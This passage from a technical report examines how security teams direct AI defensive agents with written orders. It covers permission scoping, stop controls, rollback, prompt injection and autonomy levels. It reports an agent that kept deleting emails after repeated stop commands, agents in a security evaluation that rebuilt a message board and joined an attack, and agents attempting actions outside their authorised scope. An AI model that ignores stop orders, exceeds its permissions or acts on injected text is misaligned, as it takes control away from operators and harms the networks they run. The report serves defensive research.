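Peng and colleagues report no figures from such records, but suggest that the records could reveal how experts' judgement differs from the trained policies and so help to improve both. A deviation shows that the intervention had an effect, but not whether it helped. Those three servers may have kept a business running or given an attacker three more machines to work from. The method also needs a simulator to calculate the expected state. To use it on a real network, somebody would have to build a model of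 the network, keep the model current and guess what the attacker would have done next.

### Rules that a live order needs

The formal state includes an order's text, but not who wrote it, which machines it covers, when it ends or how it ranks against other orders. Peng and colleagues could do without this information because they had only one order and one author, but a SOC with several people on shift needs it.

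In the payroll case from the start of this report, suppose the duty analyst writes at twenty past two, "Keep the payroll machines online until five." Half an hour later, the unknown program on the laptop starts trying passwords on a file server. A network engineer sees the new alert and writes, "Cut off anything that touches the file server." Both orders make sense, but the agent can't obey both. Following the newer order would let an engineer who may know nothing about the payroll run stop it, while following the older one would give an intruder two more hours on the file server.

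A better first order would have anticipated this:

> Until 17:00 today, do not isolate PAY-01 to PAY-06. You may still block outside addresses. If one of these machines tries to log in to a server it does not normally use, this order ends for that machine and you must alert me. The duty lead issued this order, and only the duty lead or the incident manager can change it.

The software should take the author's identity from the login, since anyone can type "issued by the duty lead". This also gives some protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants a false order in material that the agent reads. The list of machines makes clear whether "the payroll machines" includes the payroll database, and the last sentence of the order specifies what the agent should do with the engineer's message. The order was reasonable while the laptop seemed likely to be running a harmless updater,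 but it could be wrong, so the condition about unusual logins specifies the evidence that would overturn it.

A written order that expires needs a default for the agent to return to, like the default bonuses that Martinez and colleagues use once advice expires. In the payroll case, the default may be to isolate any suspicious machine. When the order expires at 17:00, the agent could then cut off six machines at once, perhaps a few minutes before the payroll run finishes. The duty lead should therefore get a warning before the order expires.

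A language model may still forget or misjudge an order like this, so the firm parts belong in software that the model can't overrule. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, describe such software for groups of agents that hand tasks to one another. It follows the rule

Scope(c) ⊆ Grant(agent(c)) ∩ Scope(p).

Here c is a task, and p is the task that delegated it. Under the rule, an agent may do only what the administrator has granted to it and what the task above it was also permitted to do. Each permission joins a type of action to a named target and can carry a deadline. A program on each host refuses any action outside these limits and ends tasks that overrun. For registered actions on outside systems, the program checks the permission again when the action takes effect, so a restriction that arrives after the agent has decided can still stop the action.

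With a rule of this kind, CyberOps-Bots could send a Block agent to the payroll subnet but deny it permission to isolate the six machines. The RL agent would then have to comply with the order even though it can't read it. This works only for orders that software can check, such as "Do not isolate PAY-01". An order to "prioritize the availability of the server subnet" requires a judgement about the attack. An operator who cares about both has to write both orders, but can rely only on the first being followed.

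An order must also reach every part of the system that can act. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) describes a defender in which fixed rules respond immediately to known threats, while a language model runs in the background, at least one detection cycle behind. The model receives a record of what the rules have already done and handles what they missed. If an operator gave an order only to the language model in such a system, the fixed rules could isolate a protected machine before the model had read the order.

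### Live orders in later studies

Later research has not yet tested a defensive agent by having security staff give it written orders during an attack. BlueSTAR comes closer to real conditions than CyberOps-Bots, because Boboila and colleagues ran it on two live practice networks against seven attack sequences drawn from real intrusions. Their main results measure how well it contained attackers and protected important machines, not how it responded to orders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) deliberately excluded human guidance from its experiments. When an agent paused for instructions, an operator typed only "continue".

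The closest test with professionals comes from penetration testing, in which specialists attack a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Their aim is the opposite of a SOC's, but they direct an agent in writing while it acts on a network, and they have to keep it within agreed limits. *Beyond Automation* (2026) compared 20 practitioners who had language-model tools with 20 matched practitioners without them. All 20 practitioners with tools began by giving the agent the whole task, including its objectives and authorised scope.

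The researchers counted 1,131 interventions, about 57 per person. About 48% steered the work, for example by choosing the next target or method, and 21% restricted what the agent was doing. People restricted the agent mostly on their own initiative. Restrictions made up 39% of the interventions people started themselves, compared with 7% of their replies to something the agent had reported. An agent that waits for a person to answer its questions may therefore miss much of what that person would want to forbid.

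The agent changed direction after 39% of the steering messages and 44% of the restrictions, and usually continued on the same path after the rest. An agent told to scan more gently can comply without changing its target, so these figures don't measure obedience. The number of attempted actions outside the authorised scope is more informative. Fifteen of the 20 people with tools had at least one such attempt, compared with two of the 20 without. The totals were 505 and 8, although four people accounted for 87% of the 505. An agent working alone made 73 attempts, and 16 of the 20 people with tools had fewer. This suggests that supervision helps, but the comparison rests on a single autonomous run.

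*Beyond Automation* also surveyed 167 practitioners. Of the 60 who usually delegate a whole goal to the agent, 43% listed violations of scope or safety limits among their most frequent problems, compared with one of the 18 who use a language model only for local help. One delegator explained that limits can disappear when the software compresses a long conversation, and that the model sometimes breaks limits that are still in its input. An order's position in a long record may therefore matter as much as its wording.

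Human direction can still be useful. In the same experiment, 13 of the 20 people with tools found weaknesses on the internal network, which the autonomous agent never entered. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) likewise found that agents often got stuck in ways that a brief human intervention could fix. It recommends that agents do most of the work while people give occasional, well-chosen guidance. In both studies, the uneven effects of human guidance were a bigger problem than agents ignoring people.

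The best controlled measurement of how agents handle a change of orders comes from outside security. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave six language models 165 tasks on working copies of websites, such as an online shop and a map service. About 60% of the way through, a simulated user added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition. The models then had up to 30 more actions to meet the final request.

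When a requirement was added, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 55% of the tasks, and the weakest, Mistral-Large-3, about 23%. The models did most of their adapting within ten actions of the interruption. Corrections were the strictest test, because a model that carried on with the original request almost always failed. Opus passed 50% there too. These models are from 2025, and current ones should do better. The scores also depend on how hard the tasks are, so a model may fail even if it understood the new order perfectly. Zou and colleagues didn't test the models with the complete request from the start, so it is unknown how much the interruption itself affected the scores. *SteerSearch* (2026) makes this comparison for models that search for answers to questions. Models trained only on single questions did worse when the same question arrived in pieces while they worked.

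A delay of ten actions can matter in a security operations center (SOC). Ten more log searches would do little harm, but isolating ten more machines could shut down an office. An operator who needs an immediate change should therefore halt the agent's actions before writing the new order.

### Stopping the agent and undoing its work

A typed "stop" is a written order and can fail like any other. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta AI, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and not to act until told. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced Yue's account and screenshots. The inbox was so large that the software compressed the agent's working text and lost Yue's instruction, and the agent began deleting emails. Within about two minutes, Yue typed "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent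 kept running commands. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue reportedly had to terminate it on the computer where it was running. A dependable stop control ends the program or cancels its credentials, so it works even if the model doesn't follow the order.

Ending one agent may not be enough when several work together. Zhan and colleagues tested this in a smart-home system where one agent's faulty schedule led another to send wrong commands to a lamp. When the alarm came late, the second agent had already read the schedule, so cancelling it at its source let 13 bad commands through, as many as doing nothing. Blocking all device commands stopped the 13, but also stopped ten from a healthy agent that had never read the schedule. Airlock, which keeps a record of what each agent has read, used that record to trace the schedule, and it stopped the 13 while letting the ten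 through. In these tests an alarm triggered the response, not an operator, and the method depends on the alarm naming the right source. If the planner in CyberOps-Bots were halted, a Block agent might similarly keep isolating machines in the subnet it had already received.

Replacement agents can also undo a stop. Zhan and colleagues recount an incident of July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents, during an internal security evaluation, turned a shared software store into a message board. Staff halted the experiments and wiped the store but left open a route that new agents could use. Within two days, newly started agents had built another board, and about 700 of them later joined an attack on the company Hugging Face.

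Stopping an agent leaves its earlier actions in place, so the operator may also need to reverse them. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a SOC agent that must write a reversal script for every action it proposes. The script goes into the analyst's incident ticket, and the analyst can run it with one click. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents' memory and stored state, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27, and some of those only correct the agent's own records. If an agent has isolated a server because of a mistaken order, deleting the order from its memory doesn't reconnect the server. To find everything that needs reversing, the operator needs the software to have recorded each action as it happened, along with the order the agent was following.

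Even a correct reversal script can do damage if the network has changed since the agent acted. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) gives the example of restoring a file from a saved copy, which can erase a colleague's later work. Similarly, if an agent changes the firewall at 2:00 and an analyst adds three blocks by hand at 2:30, restoring the settings from before 2:00 would also remove the analyst's blocks. The script should therefore check for later changes first, and reverse only the agent's own change.

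When an operator can safely reverse an action also depends on the attacker. Boboila and colleagues point out that a stolen password stays dangerous after every visible trace of the theft has gone. If an operator unblocks the account too early, the intruder can log back in, but legitimate users are locked out while the block remains. Changing the password solves this for an ordinary account. But on a Windows network, services and scheduled tasks across the organisation may depend on the main administrator account's old password, and nobody has a reliable list of them. BlueSTAR's designers concluded that no automated system can safely reset that password during an attack, so the agent can only keep the block in place and report to the operator.

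## Why written guidance is misread or overridden

An agent can receive an order intact and still take the wrong action. The model may read a word in a sense the operator didn't intend, or respond differently from the model the operator tested the wording on. It may favor general security knowledge over the facts it was given, or mistake an outsider's text for an instruction. Some of the earliest evidence comes from a 2025 experiment in which language models defended a simulated network as a team.

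### Language models in the CAGE 4 exercise

*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) used CAGE 4, a team exercise built on the same CybORG simulator as CAGE 1 and CAGE 2. Five defenders divide seven subnets between them. Simulated employees use the network and occasionally let the attacker in by falling for a phishing message. The team loses points when employees can't use a service, whether the attacker or a defender caused the outage.

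At every step, the software sent the model two messages. One, which never changed, gave the model the role of a cybersecurity expert, defined the available actions and showed sample answers. The other described what the defender could currently see. The model replied with an action and a reason. Castro and colleagues left out the scoring rules to see how a model would act on a realistic network.

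Each experiment ran for two episodes of 500 steps. Against a range of attackers, a team running GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, averaged −2,547 points. A team of RL agents based on KEEP, one of the best entries in the CAGE 4 competition, averaged −493. A run took the language model team 4,705 seconds on average, about 104 times as long as the RL team's 45 seconds. In a separate measurement, the language model took about 150 times as long to choose an action.

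The RL team had trained on the scoring rules, which the language models never saw, so the gap in points partly reflects missing information. Against an attacker that concentrated on critical services, the language models scored worse than no defence. Castro and colleagues attribute this result to the scoring, which counts outages but ignores an intruder's control of a machine.

### Words with more than one meaning

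In CybORG, the "Remove" action deletes malicious processes from a machine. When the prompt didn't define the word, the model interpreted it as disconnecting the machine. On the payroll officer's laptop, that misreading would stop the payroll when the operator only wanted to end one program. Castro and colleagues added a definition of every action to the prompt, and Tholl and colleagues later did the same for CAGE 2.

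A definition can also mislead. "Restore" returns a machine to a clean state but takes it out of service for a while, and the prompt warned that this could disrupt users. The model avoided restoring machines and mostly placed decoys, which are fake services meant to attract an attacker. Castro and colleagues suspect that their warning caused this, although they didn't test a prompt without it. Avoiding the action was probably a mistake. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) reports about 77 restores per episode by the original KEEP team, even though each one lowers the score by a point. A warning about an action's drawbacks should therefore also state when the action is still worth taking, for example when an intruder has administrator rights.

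The prompt also left out "Sleep", the action that lets a defender wait, because Castro and colleagues wanted to keep the model active. But in CAGE 4, placing a decoy takes two time steps and restoring a machine takes five. The model's input showed when an action was in progress, but the prompt listed no action for waiting.

The effect shows up in the model's logged reasons. Castro and colleagues took one episode in which the model o3-mini controlled one defender and RL agents controlled the other four. They dropped the first step, which left 499 reasons. As in document retrieval, a model converted each reason into a list of numbers, 3,072 in this case. The researchers compressed each list to three numbers and applied k-means, which groups points around a chosen number of centres. Two standard checks suggested four groups. GPT-4o wrote a summary of each group, and the researchers wrote their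 own.

| Number of reasons | Situation the model described | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| 202 | No suspicious activity | Place a decoy or analyse a machine |
| 103 | Repeated minor connections, or a warning from another defender | Analyse, or remove processes as a precaution |
| 93 | A decoy or an analysis had failed | Analyse to find out why |
| 101 | A decoy was still being placed | Analyse to check the decoy |

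Castro and colleagues interpreted the 101 reasons about unfinished decoys as attempts to make sure the decoys worked. Rice and colleagues found another explanation in the simulator's code, which discards any order that arrives while a defender is busy and gives no error. If the decoys were still in progress, as the model wrote, about a fifth of the logged reasons are for analyses that never ran.

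Sorting reasons by theme can't show whether they are true. Castro and colleagues found factual errors only by reading the log. The defenders warned one another with one-byte messages in which each bit had a fixed meaning. The model sometimes attributed a message to the wrong defender, or gave an action a different meaning from the one defined in the prompt. The researchers saw several misread messages but did not publish a count.

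An operator can't rely on the model to point out that an order is ambiguous. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) removed details from programming tasks and asked models for several answers to each. The answers became 2.8 times as inconsistent on average, but on many tasks a model chose the same reading every time. An operator therefore can't tell from identical answers alone whether the order was clear or the model repeated the same guess.

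### The same words on different models

Castro and colleagues also tested prompts with different amounts of guidance. A language model controlled one defender, and the others followed the exercise's default strategy. The table shows average scores, and scores closer to zero are better.

| Model | Task description only | With sample answers | With sample answers and an expert role |
|---|---|---|---|
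| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −4,620 | −4,349.5 | −4,307 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −2,888 | −3,219 | −3,810 |
| o1-mini | −3,890.5 | −3,243.5 | −3,022 |

The same additions improved o1-mini's score by about 870 points and worsened GPT-4o-mini's by about 920. Each average covers two episodes, so either change could be luck. The all-language-model team's scores had a standard deviation of about 500 points. If single episodes vary that much here, the difference between two such averages also has a standard error of about 500. The gap of nearly 1,800 points between the two models' changes is harder to attribute to chance. Castro and colleagues nevertheless used the fullest prompt for every model. GPT-4o-mini had done worst with that prompt, so its score of −2,547 may understate what it could achieve.

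A new version of the same model can also respond differently. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 requirements across three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. When the prompt didn't mention a requirement, the models still met it almost perfectly in 41% of cases, but this fell to 23% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions. Most of a SOC's local rules are conditional, such as closing a tunnelling alert only if it comes from a student's device, so an agent is unlikely to guess them.

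Unstated requirements were also less stable. When a newer model version replaced an older one, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. But models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt contains many of them. The models met 98.7% of requirements when each was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, GPT-4o met 85% and the smaller Llama 3.3 about 80%. These models date from 2024, and newer ones probably handle longer lists, but an operator should still keep a prompt short enough for the important rules to stand out.

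### What newer models have done since

Language models have become much stronger defenders since Castro's experiment. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* tested them against a language-model attacker on practice networks. The best defensive set-up cut the share of target files the attacker captured from 100% to zero on networks of 6 and 30 machines. In a military-style exercise, the attacker took over all 16 machines when nobody defended them and none when an agent did.

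The choice of model still mattered. With the same untuned prompt, the small model alias2-mini matched Claude Opus 4.6 on several networks. On a simulated company network, it detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus but still lost 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. It had failed to change stolen passwords and had locked itself out. Opus reduced the number of machines lost by 45%.

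Newer models can also be too eager to act. In *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026), four models each handled 40 simulated incidents with the same prompt, which evidently produced very different thresholds for action. GPT-5.2 took containment actions in every incident, starting around step 4 of 15, and hit at least one wrong target in 82.5% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted in 62.5% of incidents, started around step 11, and hit a wrong target in 45%. The prompt listed every containment tool with examples of its use, which may have encouraged the models to act.

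Some researchers now rely less on wording and more on the structure around the model. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, compared five common ways of running a triage agent on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. All five missed at least 40% of the attacks. When asked to review its own verdicts, the agent corrected 16 wrong ones but changed 79 right ones to wrong. The researchers built AIDA, in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a judge requires stronger evidence for dismissal than for escalation. With the same underlying model, AIDA missed 3.1% of the attacks and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

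That result may not carry over to other networks. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones, so a script that escalated everything from those two rules would have missed five attacks, while AIDA missed seven. The comparison between the designs is still informative because they all processed the same alerts.

Gao, Li and Hammar (2026), in *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, expressed priorities as numbers instead of prose. A planning program uses a weight for each server's importance to decide which server to repair first. Someone still has to choose the weights, but they leave no room for misreading. A small trained model writes the commands, and the system tries them on a virtual copy of the network. In three attack scenarios, the system cut recovery time by 15% compared with leading general-purpose models and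 raised the recovery rate by 34%. The training and the trial runs probably account for some of the gain.

### General knowledge against the facts supplied

A model applies its general security knowledge to every case, and that knowledge may conflict with what the operator has told it about a particular network. *Structured but Fragile* (Malacaria and Zhang, 2026) studied this conflict using attack graphs, in which each point is a stage the attacker has reached and each line is a step to another stage. Its seven graphs have 6 to 30 points each and are based on documented kinds of attack, such as ransomware and payment-card theft. A defender with a limited budget chooses a set of security controls, called a portfolio, and each control makes certain steps harder.

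The researchers measured the risk of a portfolio s as

R(s) = max over paths π of Π pₑ(s), for the steps e in π,

where pₑ(s) is the attacker's chance of completing step e. Multiplying the chances along a path gives the chance that the whole path succeeds, and the maximum picks out the attacker's best path. Suppose an intruder can reach a database by two routes. A defender who spends the whole budget on one route might cut the chance of success there to 10%, but R stays at 100% because the other route is open.

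The baseline was the portfolio with the lowest R, which a program calculated by treating the problem as a Stackelberg game. In this game, the defender commits to a portfolio first and the attacker then chooses the best path against it. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok chose portfolios for the same graphs and budgets, using ratings such as "high" or "medium" for each control. Their choices were close to the optimum on the four simplest scenarios but clearly worse than it on larger ones. The optimum depends on assumed values for each control, so the comparison tests reasoning within the graph and does not prove that the optimal portfolio would defend a real company.

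The four models then rated anonymous portfolios from 1 (very bad) to 6 (excellent). The researchers repeated the ratings after replacing the names of controls with neutral labels, and again after also removing the graph.

| Portfolio | Full information | Control names hidden | Names and graph hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated optimum | 4.82 | 4.77 | 4.31 |
| Chosen by the four models (range) | 4.29–4.63 | 4.48–4.83 | 3.89–4.32 |
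| Strongest controls first, ignoring the graph | 3.55 | 3.77 | 5.42 |
| Deliberately poor | 1.76 | 1.82 | 2.36 |

Hiding the names made little difference, which suggests that the models were using the graph and not just recognising familiar products. Without the graph, they gave their highest rating to the portfolio with the strongest controls. They had little other information, and the prompt required them to rate every portfolio. An agent that lacks a map of the network may also recommend strong controls in the wrong places and give no sign that it lacks information.

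A misleading label had a larger effect. Naming the deliberately poor portfolio "optimal defender" raised its average rating from 1.76 to 3.44. The true optimum averaged higher, at 4.82, but the poor portfolio beat it in 26% of individual comparisons. The prompt in this test told the models to judge portfolios by how far they reduced risk. The poor portfolio won 43% of comparisons with a vaguer prompt, and 71% when the models also gave numerical scores instead of verbal grades.

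These tests changed how the models rated fixed portfolios, not which portfolios they chose for themselves. The results matter most when an agent reviews a plan someone else wrote. An analyst who asks an agent to check "our approved containment plan" may get a more favourable answer than one who asks about "plan B".

The models most clearly favoured general knowledge over the supplied facts in the payment-card scenario. In the version with numerical scores, all four models preferred Gemini's portfolio, which favoured encrypting card data from the till to the payment processor. Security professionals widely recommend such encryption, but it didn't cover the paths in that graph well. The preference disappeared when the models used verbal grades instead. The models may have been right about real shops, since encryption makes stolen data useless and a graph can omit that benefit. An operator who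 sees an agent depart from the supplied facts should therefore check the facts as well as the agent.

Such departures are hard to notice because the model's version usually sounds sensible. In another test, the models reconstructed the attack graphs from partial information. When they had only the names of the controls and the size of the graph, the model judges scored their attack paths 8.5 out of 10 for realism but only 6.0 for matching the actual graph.

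Malacaria and Zhang recommend checking a model's advice against a formal calculation, which the models could help write. When asked for a program that finds the best portfolio, all four produced one that gave the optimal answer whenever it finished. On 36 test graphs, ChatGPT's program ran out of time once and Gemini's seven times. Such a program gives the same answer whatever the portfolio is called.

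### Text from outsiders mistaken for orders

Prompt injection works because evidence and instructions reach the model as text in the same input. A security agent can't avoid the risk by ignoring what attackers wrote, because that text is evidence. In Barnes's tests, planted text influenced the actions of all four models in a minority of runs.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that no defence can completely prevent prompt injection in models that represent instructions and data in the same way and have no enforced separation between them. Defences can still make successful attacks rarer and limit the harm they cause.

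One approach is to give instructions and evidence separate channels. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes StruQ, which puts instructions and data in different fields and trains the model to follow only the instruction field. A related method trains models to prioritize instructions from a higher authority. But *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) notes that StruQ requires a retrained model and a changed interface, which is difficult for a SOC that rents a closed model. The SOC can still mark evidence as untrusted and add a written warning. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful but not a hard security boundary.

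Another approach is to authenticate orders. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) sets three conditions. Software must use the channel a text arrived through, not its content, to decide whether the text is a command. It must be able to check this before anything runs, and no text classed as data may trigger an operation reserved for commands. The software would therefore treat an order from a logged-in duty lead as a command and an email signed "duty lead" as data.

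A security agent can't apply that last condition to everything it does, because its job is to act on data. If a log shows an intruder on a laptop, the agent should be able to isolate the laptop. The condition works better when applied to the agent's rules. Evidence may influence which permitted action the agent takes, but it must never change the agent's goals or permissions.

Limits on an agent's possible actions apply even if the model has been deceived. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends that software outside the model check every tool call against a policy, as Airlock does for groups of agents. The list of allowed actions can also be very short. In CAGE 2, Martinez and colleagues let their language model recommend only three kinds of action, although the RL agent could choose from 145 actions.

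These limits can't prevent a harmful use of a permitted action. An agent allowed to close alerts can be misled into closing a real alert, and the policy check will allow it, which is another reason for people to review a sample of closed alerts. Filters that look for suspicious wording may also block harmless text, a particular nuisance in a SOC, where ordinary reports routinely quote attackers.

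### Testing guidance like code

Operators can best address these failures by testing guidance before they rely on it. Programmers run a fixed set of tests after each change to a program, because even a small change can break something elsewhere. A SOC can test its prompts and rules in the same way.

For the university's tunnelling rule, the tests might use several fixed scenarios. In one, a student's laptop opens a tunnel from a hall of residence, and the agent should close the alert. In others, the tunnelling program runs on the admissions server or the student's account has another open alert, and the agent should escalate. The tests should include both outcomes, because otherwise an agent that escalated everything would pass. Running the same scenarios without the rule shows whether the rule makes any difference. The software should score what the agent does in a test environment, as Barnes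 did, and ignore how well it describes its plan.

Paraphrase tests check whether the agent's action depends on how a rule or alert happens to be worded. The tester rewords the rule or alert without changing its meaning, or replaces machine names with neutral labels, and the agent should still do the same thing. Rewording can change the meaning by accident, so a few analysts should first confirm that the right answer is still clear. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of how reliably language models answer easy questions, used a similar check. Four people answered each draft question independently, and the researchers dropped the questions that fewer than three got right, about a fifth of the total.

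One run per scenario isn't enough. If an agent misreads a rule in 5% of runs, ten runs will miss the problem about 60% of the time, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Small differences in scores need even more care, because Rice and colleagues ran identical copies of KEEP on the same 100 scenarios and got averages up to 15 points apart. If another model scores the runs, its input shouldn't show which version of the guidance is new, because a label easily swayed the raters in Malacaria and Zhang's study.

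The whole set should run again after every model change, including updates the supplier makes without notice. Yang and colleagues recommend checking unstated requirements too, because those are the most likely to break. In their tests, an update to GPT-4o that kept the model's name made it 48% less likely to produce text readers could skim. A similar change in how readily an agent isolates machines would do far more damage.

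Tests cover only the situations that somebody thought of, and alerts from unfamiliar programs will keep arriving, as they did in the REFINE study. Orders written during an attack are a harder problem because nobody has time to test them. A SOC can test a few standard orders in advance, such as one that keeps certain machines online until a set time, with blanks for the machine names and the deadline. The duty analyst then only has to fill in the blanks, and software can check the names against a list of real machines before the agent receives the order.

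## Deciding which actions wait for a person's approval

Even well-tested guidance sometimes fails, so a SOC also has to decide which actions an agent may take before a person reviews them. A single rule for all of the agent's actions rarely works. In the payroll case, the agent might search logs, block an outside address, isolate the laptop or wipe its disk. A needless log search wastes a few seconds, while wiping the wrong disk permanently destroys work and evidence.

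Some frameworks nevertheless give each agent a single rating. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* criticises one from Amazon Web Services because its rating doesn't clearly distinguish between an agent that can change data only with approval and one that can only read data but works entirely alone. A SOC needs to decide both what an agent may do and whether it needs approval first.

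### Five levels of autonomy

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) adapts the levels of automation used for self-driving cars. Each level covers part of an autonomy score, A, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Level | A | What the AI does | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | About 0 | Nothing | Reviews logs and blocks addresses by hand |
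| 1, AI-assisted | 0.2–0.4 | Ranks alerts and recommends actions | Decides and acts |
| 2, semi-autonomous | 0.4–0.6 | Prepares a response, such as isolating a critical server | Approves or rejects it |
| 3, conditionally autonomous | 0.7–0.8 | Removes phishing emails, blocks addresses, isolates machines | Watches and handles exceptions |
| 4, fully autonomous | 0.9–1.0 | Runs the whole response, including recovery | Audits from time to time and sets policy |

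A person is in the loop at Level 2 and on the loop at Level 3. The level depends on the task. Mohsin and colleagues suggest an autonomy score of 0.8 to 1 for blocking an address known to be malicious, but 0.1 to 0.3 for investigating an attack on a previously unknown flaw.

They also propose a formula for the score:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − Trust).

C is the task's complexity, R is its risk, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each counts. Trust is a weighted average of how well the system explains itself (E), its past performance (P) and its certainty, where U is uncertainty:

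Trust = α₁E + α₂P + α₃(1 − U).

The human share of control is whatever remains, H = 1 − A.

The formula is more useful as a list of things to consider than as a way to set permissions. It gives strange results for actions that are simple but dangerous. Isolating a payment server takes one command, so suppose C is 0.2, R is 0.8 and both weights are 0.5. With a trust of 0.2, A is 0.6, and an analyst must approve the isolation. With a trust of 0.9, A is 0.95, and the analyst only audits it later. At a trust of 1, the agent gets full autonomy whatever the risk. A good record makes a mistake less likely, but it doesn't reduce the damage a mistake would do. The formula also leaves out how fast the attack is moving and whether anyone can undo the action.

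The equation for H has a different problem, because a person can be formally in control and contribute nothing. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve everything as a formality, the agent has more autonomy than its policy states. It recommends measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal.

Mohsin and colleagues tested their levels in war games set in a simulated port with 55 virtual machines. The attackers targeted depth sensors in the shipping channel, a conveyor belt for iron ore and a driverless train. The human defenders worked with CyberAlly, an assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT models. At first, analysts checked everything it flagged. As they came to trust it, they let it sort routine alerts under supervision, and later isolate some machines and block addresses by itself.

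The reported gains are large. The share of false positives fell from 70% to 35%, investigations took one hour instead of three, and the average response time fell from eight hours to 90 minutes. However, the war games did not include a comparison with the same assistant held at a fixed level of autonomy, so the gains may come entirely from the assistant and not from gradually increasing its autonomy. CyberAlly had also been trained on records from the same series of exercises, so the attacks may have been familiar. Analysts had to reverse some blocks that CyberAlly was not meant to make, but Mohsin and colleagues do not say how many. That number would matter most to a SOC deciding whether to move an agent up a level.

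### The Security Autonomy Matrix

In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) proposes recording such decisions in a table, with one row for each security workflow in which an AI agent's mistakes would be damaging or hard to reverse. Zeltser distinguishes the agent's authority (what it may do) from its autonomy (how independently it may do it). The autonomy levels are Manual, Advisory, Supervised, Conditional and Independent, and they resemble those of Mohsin and colleagues. At the Supervised level, a person approves each action, while at the Conditional level the agent acts within set limits and a person handles the exceptions.

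In a summary published by the SANS Institute, Zeltser calls the step from Supervised to Conditional the biggest jump in authority, because the agent can then act without anyone approving each action. An agent can operate at different levels within one workflow. For example, it might search every mailbox for phishing emails on its own but need approval for each deletion.

An invented row for containing a suspicious machine might look like this:

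| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Read logs: Independent. Block an outside address or isolate a laptop: Conditional. Isolate a payment server: Supervised. Wipe a disk: Advisory. |
| Accountable person | Head of security operations |
| Gate | The duty analyst approves the isolation of a payment server and can release any isolated laptop. |
| Residual risk | A wrongful isolation stops someone's work. Isolation of a laptop ends after two hours unless an analyst extends it. |
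| Reevaluation trigger | Two wrongful isolations in a quarter, or a new model version. The row expires on 31 March 2027. |

The accountable person answers for the agent's actions and does not have to be the analyst on duty who approves them. The security leader owns the whole matrix, as with any other security policy. The agent's autonomy expires unless someone renews it based on current evidence. A change of model reopens the decision early, because the agent's track record comes from the old model.

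Many organisations have no such policy. Zeltser cites the 2026 SANS survey, in which 41% of organisations used generative AI for security under a strict policy and 39% used it informally with no policy at all. A filled-in table doesn't restrict the tools until someone enters each row in their permission settings. Where the tools can't enforce a row, someone has to check it by hand.

Zeltser sorts actions into five classes: Read, Write, Send, Spend and Delete. These are too coarse for containment, because isolating a laptop and isolating a payment server both count as Writes (changes to a setting) but have very different consequences. Zeltser's other test handles this difference better by comparing the "blast radius" of a mistake (how far the damage would spread) with how fast someone can reverse it. Under the matrix, the security leader judges that balance, and a rough calculation can help.

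### When asking is worth the wait

Suppose an agent proposes a containment action that would stop a real attack at once. Whether it should ask first depends on eight quantities:

- p, the chance that the attack is real
- F, the cost of wrongly containing something harmless
- r, the chance that a reviewer stops a wrongful containment
- d, the damage a real attack does per minute
- T, the number of minutes the agent waits for an answer
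- m, the chance that a reviewer refuses a rightful containment
- L, the extra loss after such a refusal
- w, the cost of the reviewer's time

| | The attack is real | The event is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0 | F |
| Ask first | w + dT + mL | w + (1 − r)F |

Weighting each column by its probability gives an expected cost of (1 − p)F for acting at once, and w + p(dT + mL) + (1 − p)(1 − r)F for asking. Asking is therefore cheaper when

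(1 − p)rF > w + p(dT + mL).

The left side is the expected harm from the wrongful containments that the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the harm that asking causes through delay, further damage and mistaken refusals.

For example, let p = 0.9, r = 0.6, d = $500, T = 10, m = 0.05, L = $100,000 and w = $50. The right side is then 50 + 0.9 × (5,000 + 5,000), or $9,050. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs F = $50,000, the left side is 0.1 × 0.6 × 50,000, or $3,000, so the agent should act without asking. For a payment server with F = $500,000, the left side is $30,000, so the agent should ask for approval. With these numbers, it should ask when F is above about $151,000.

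The result is sensitive to p, and p is usually the agent's own estimate. The agent should act only if p is above

p* = (rF − w) / (rF + dT + mL),

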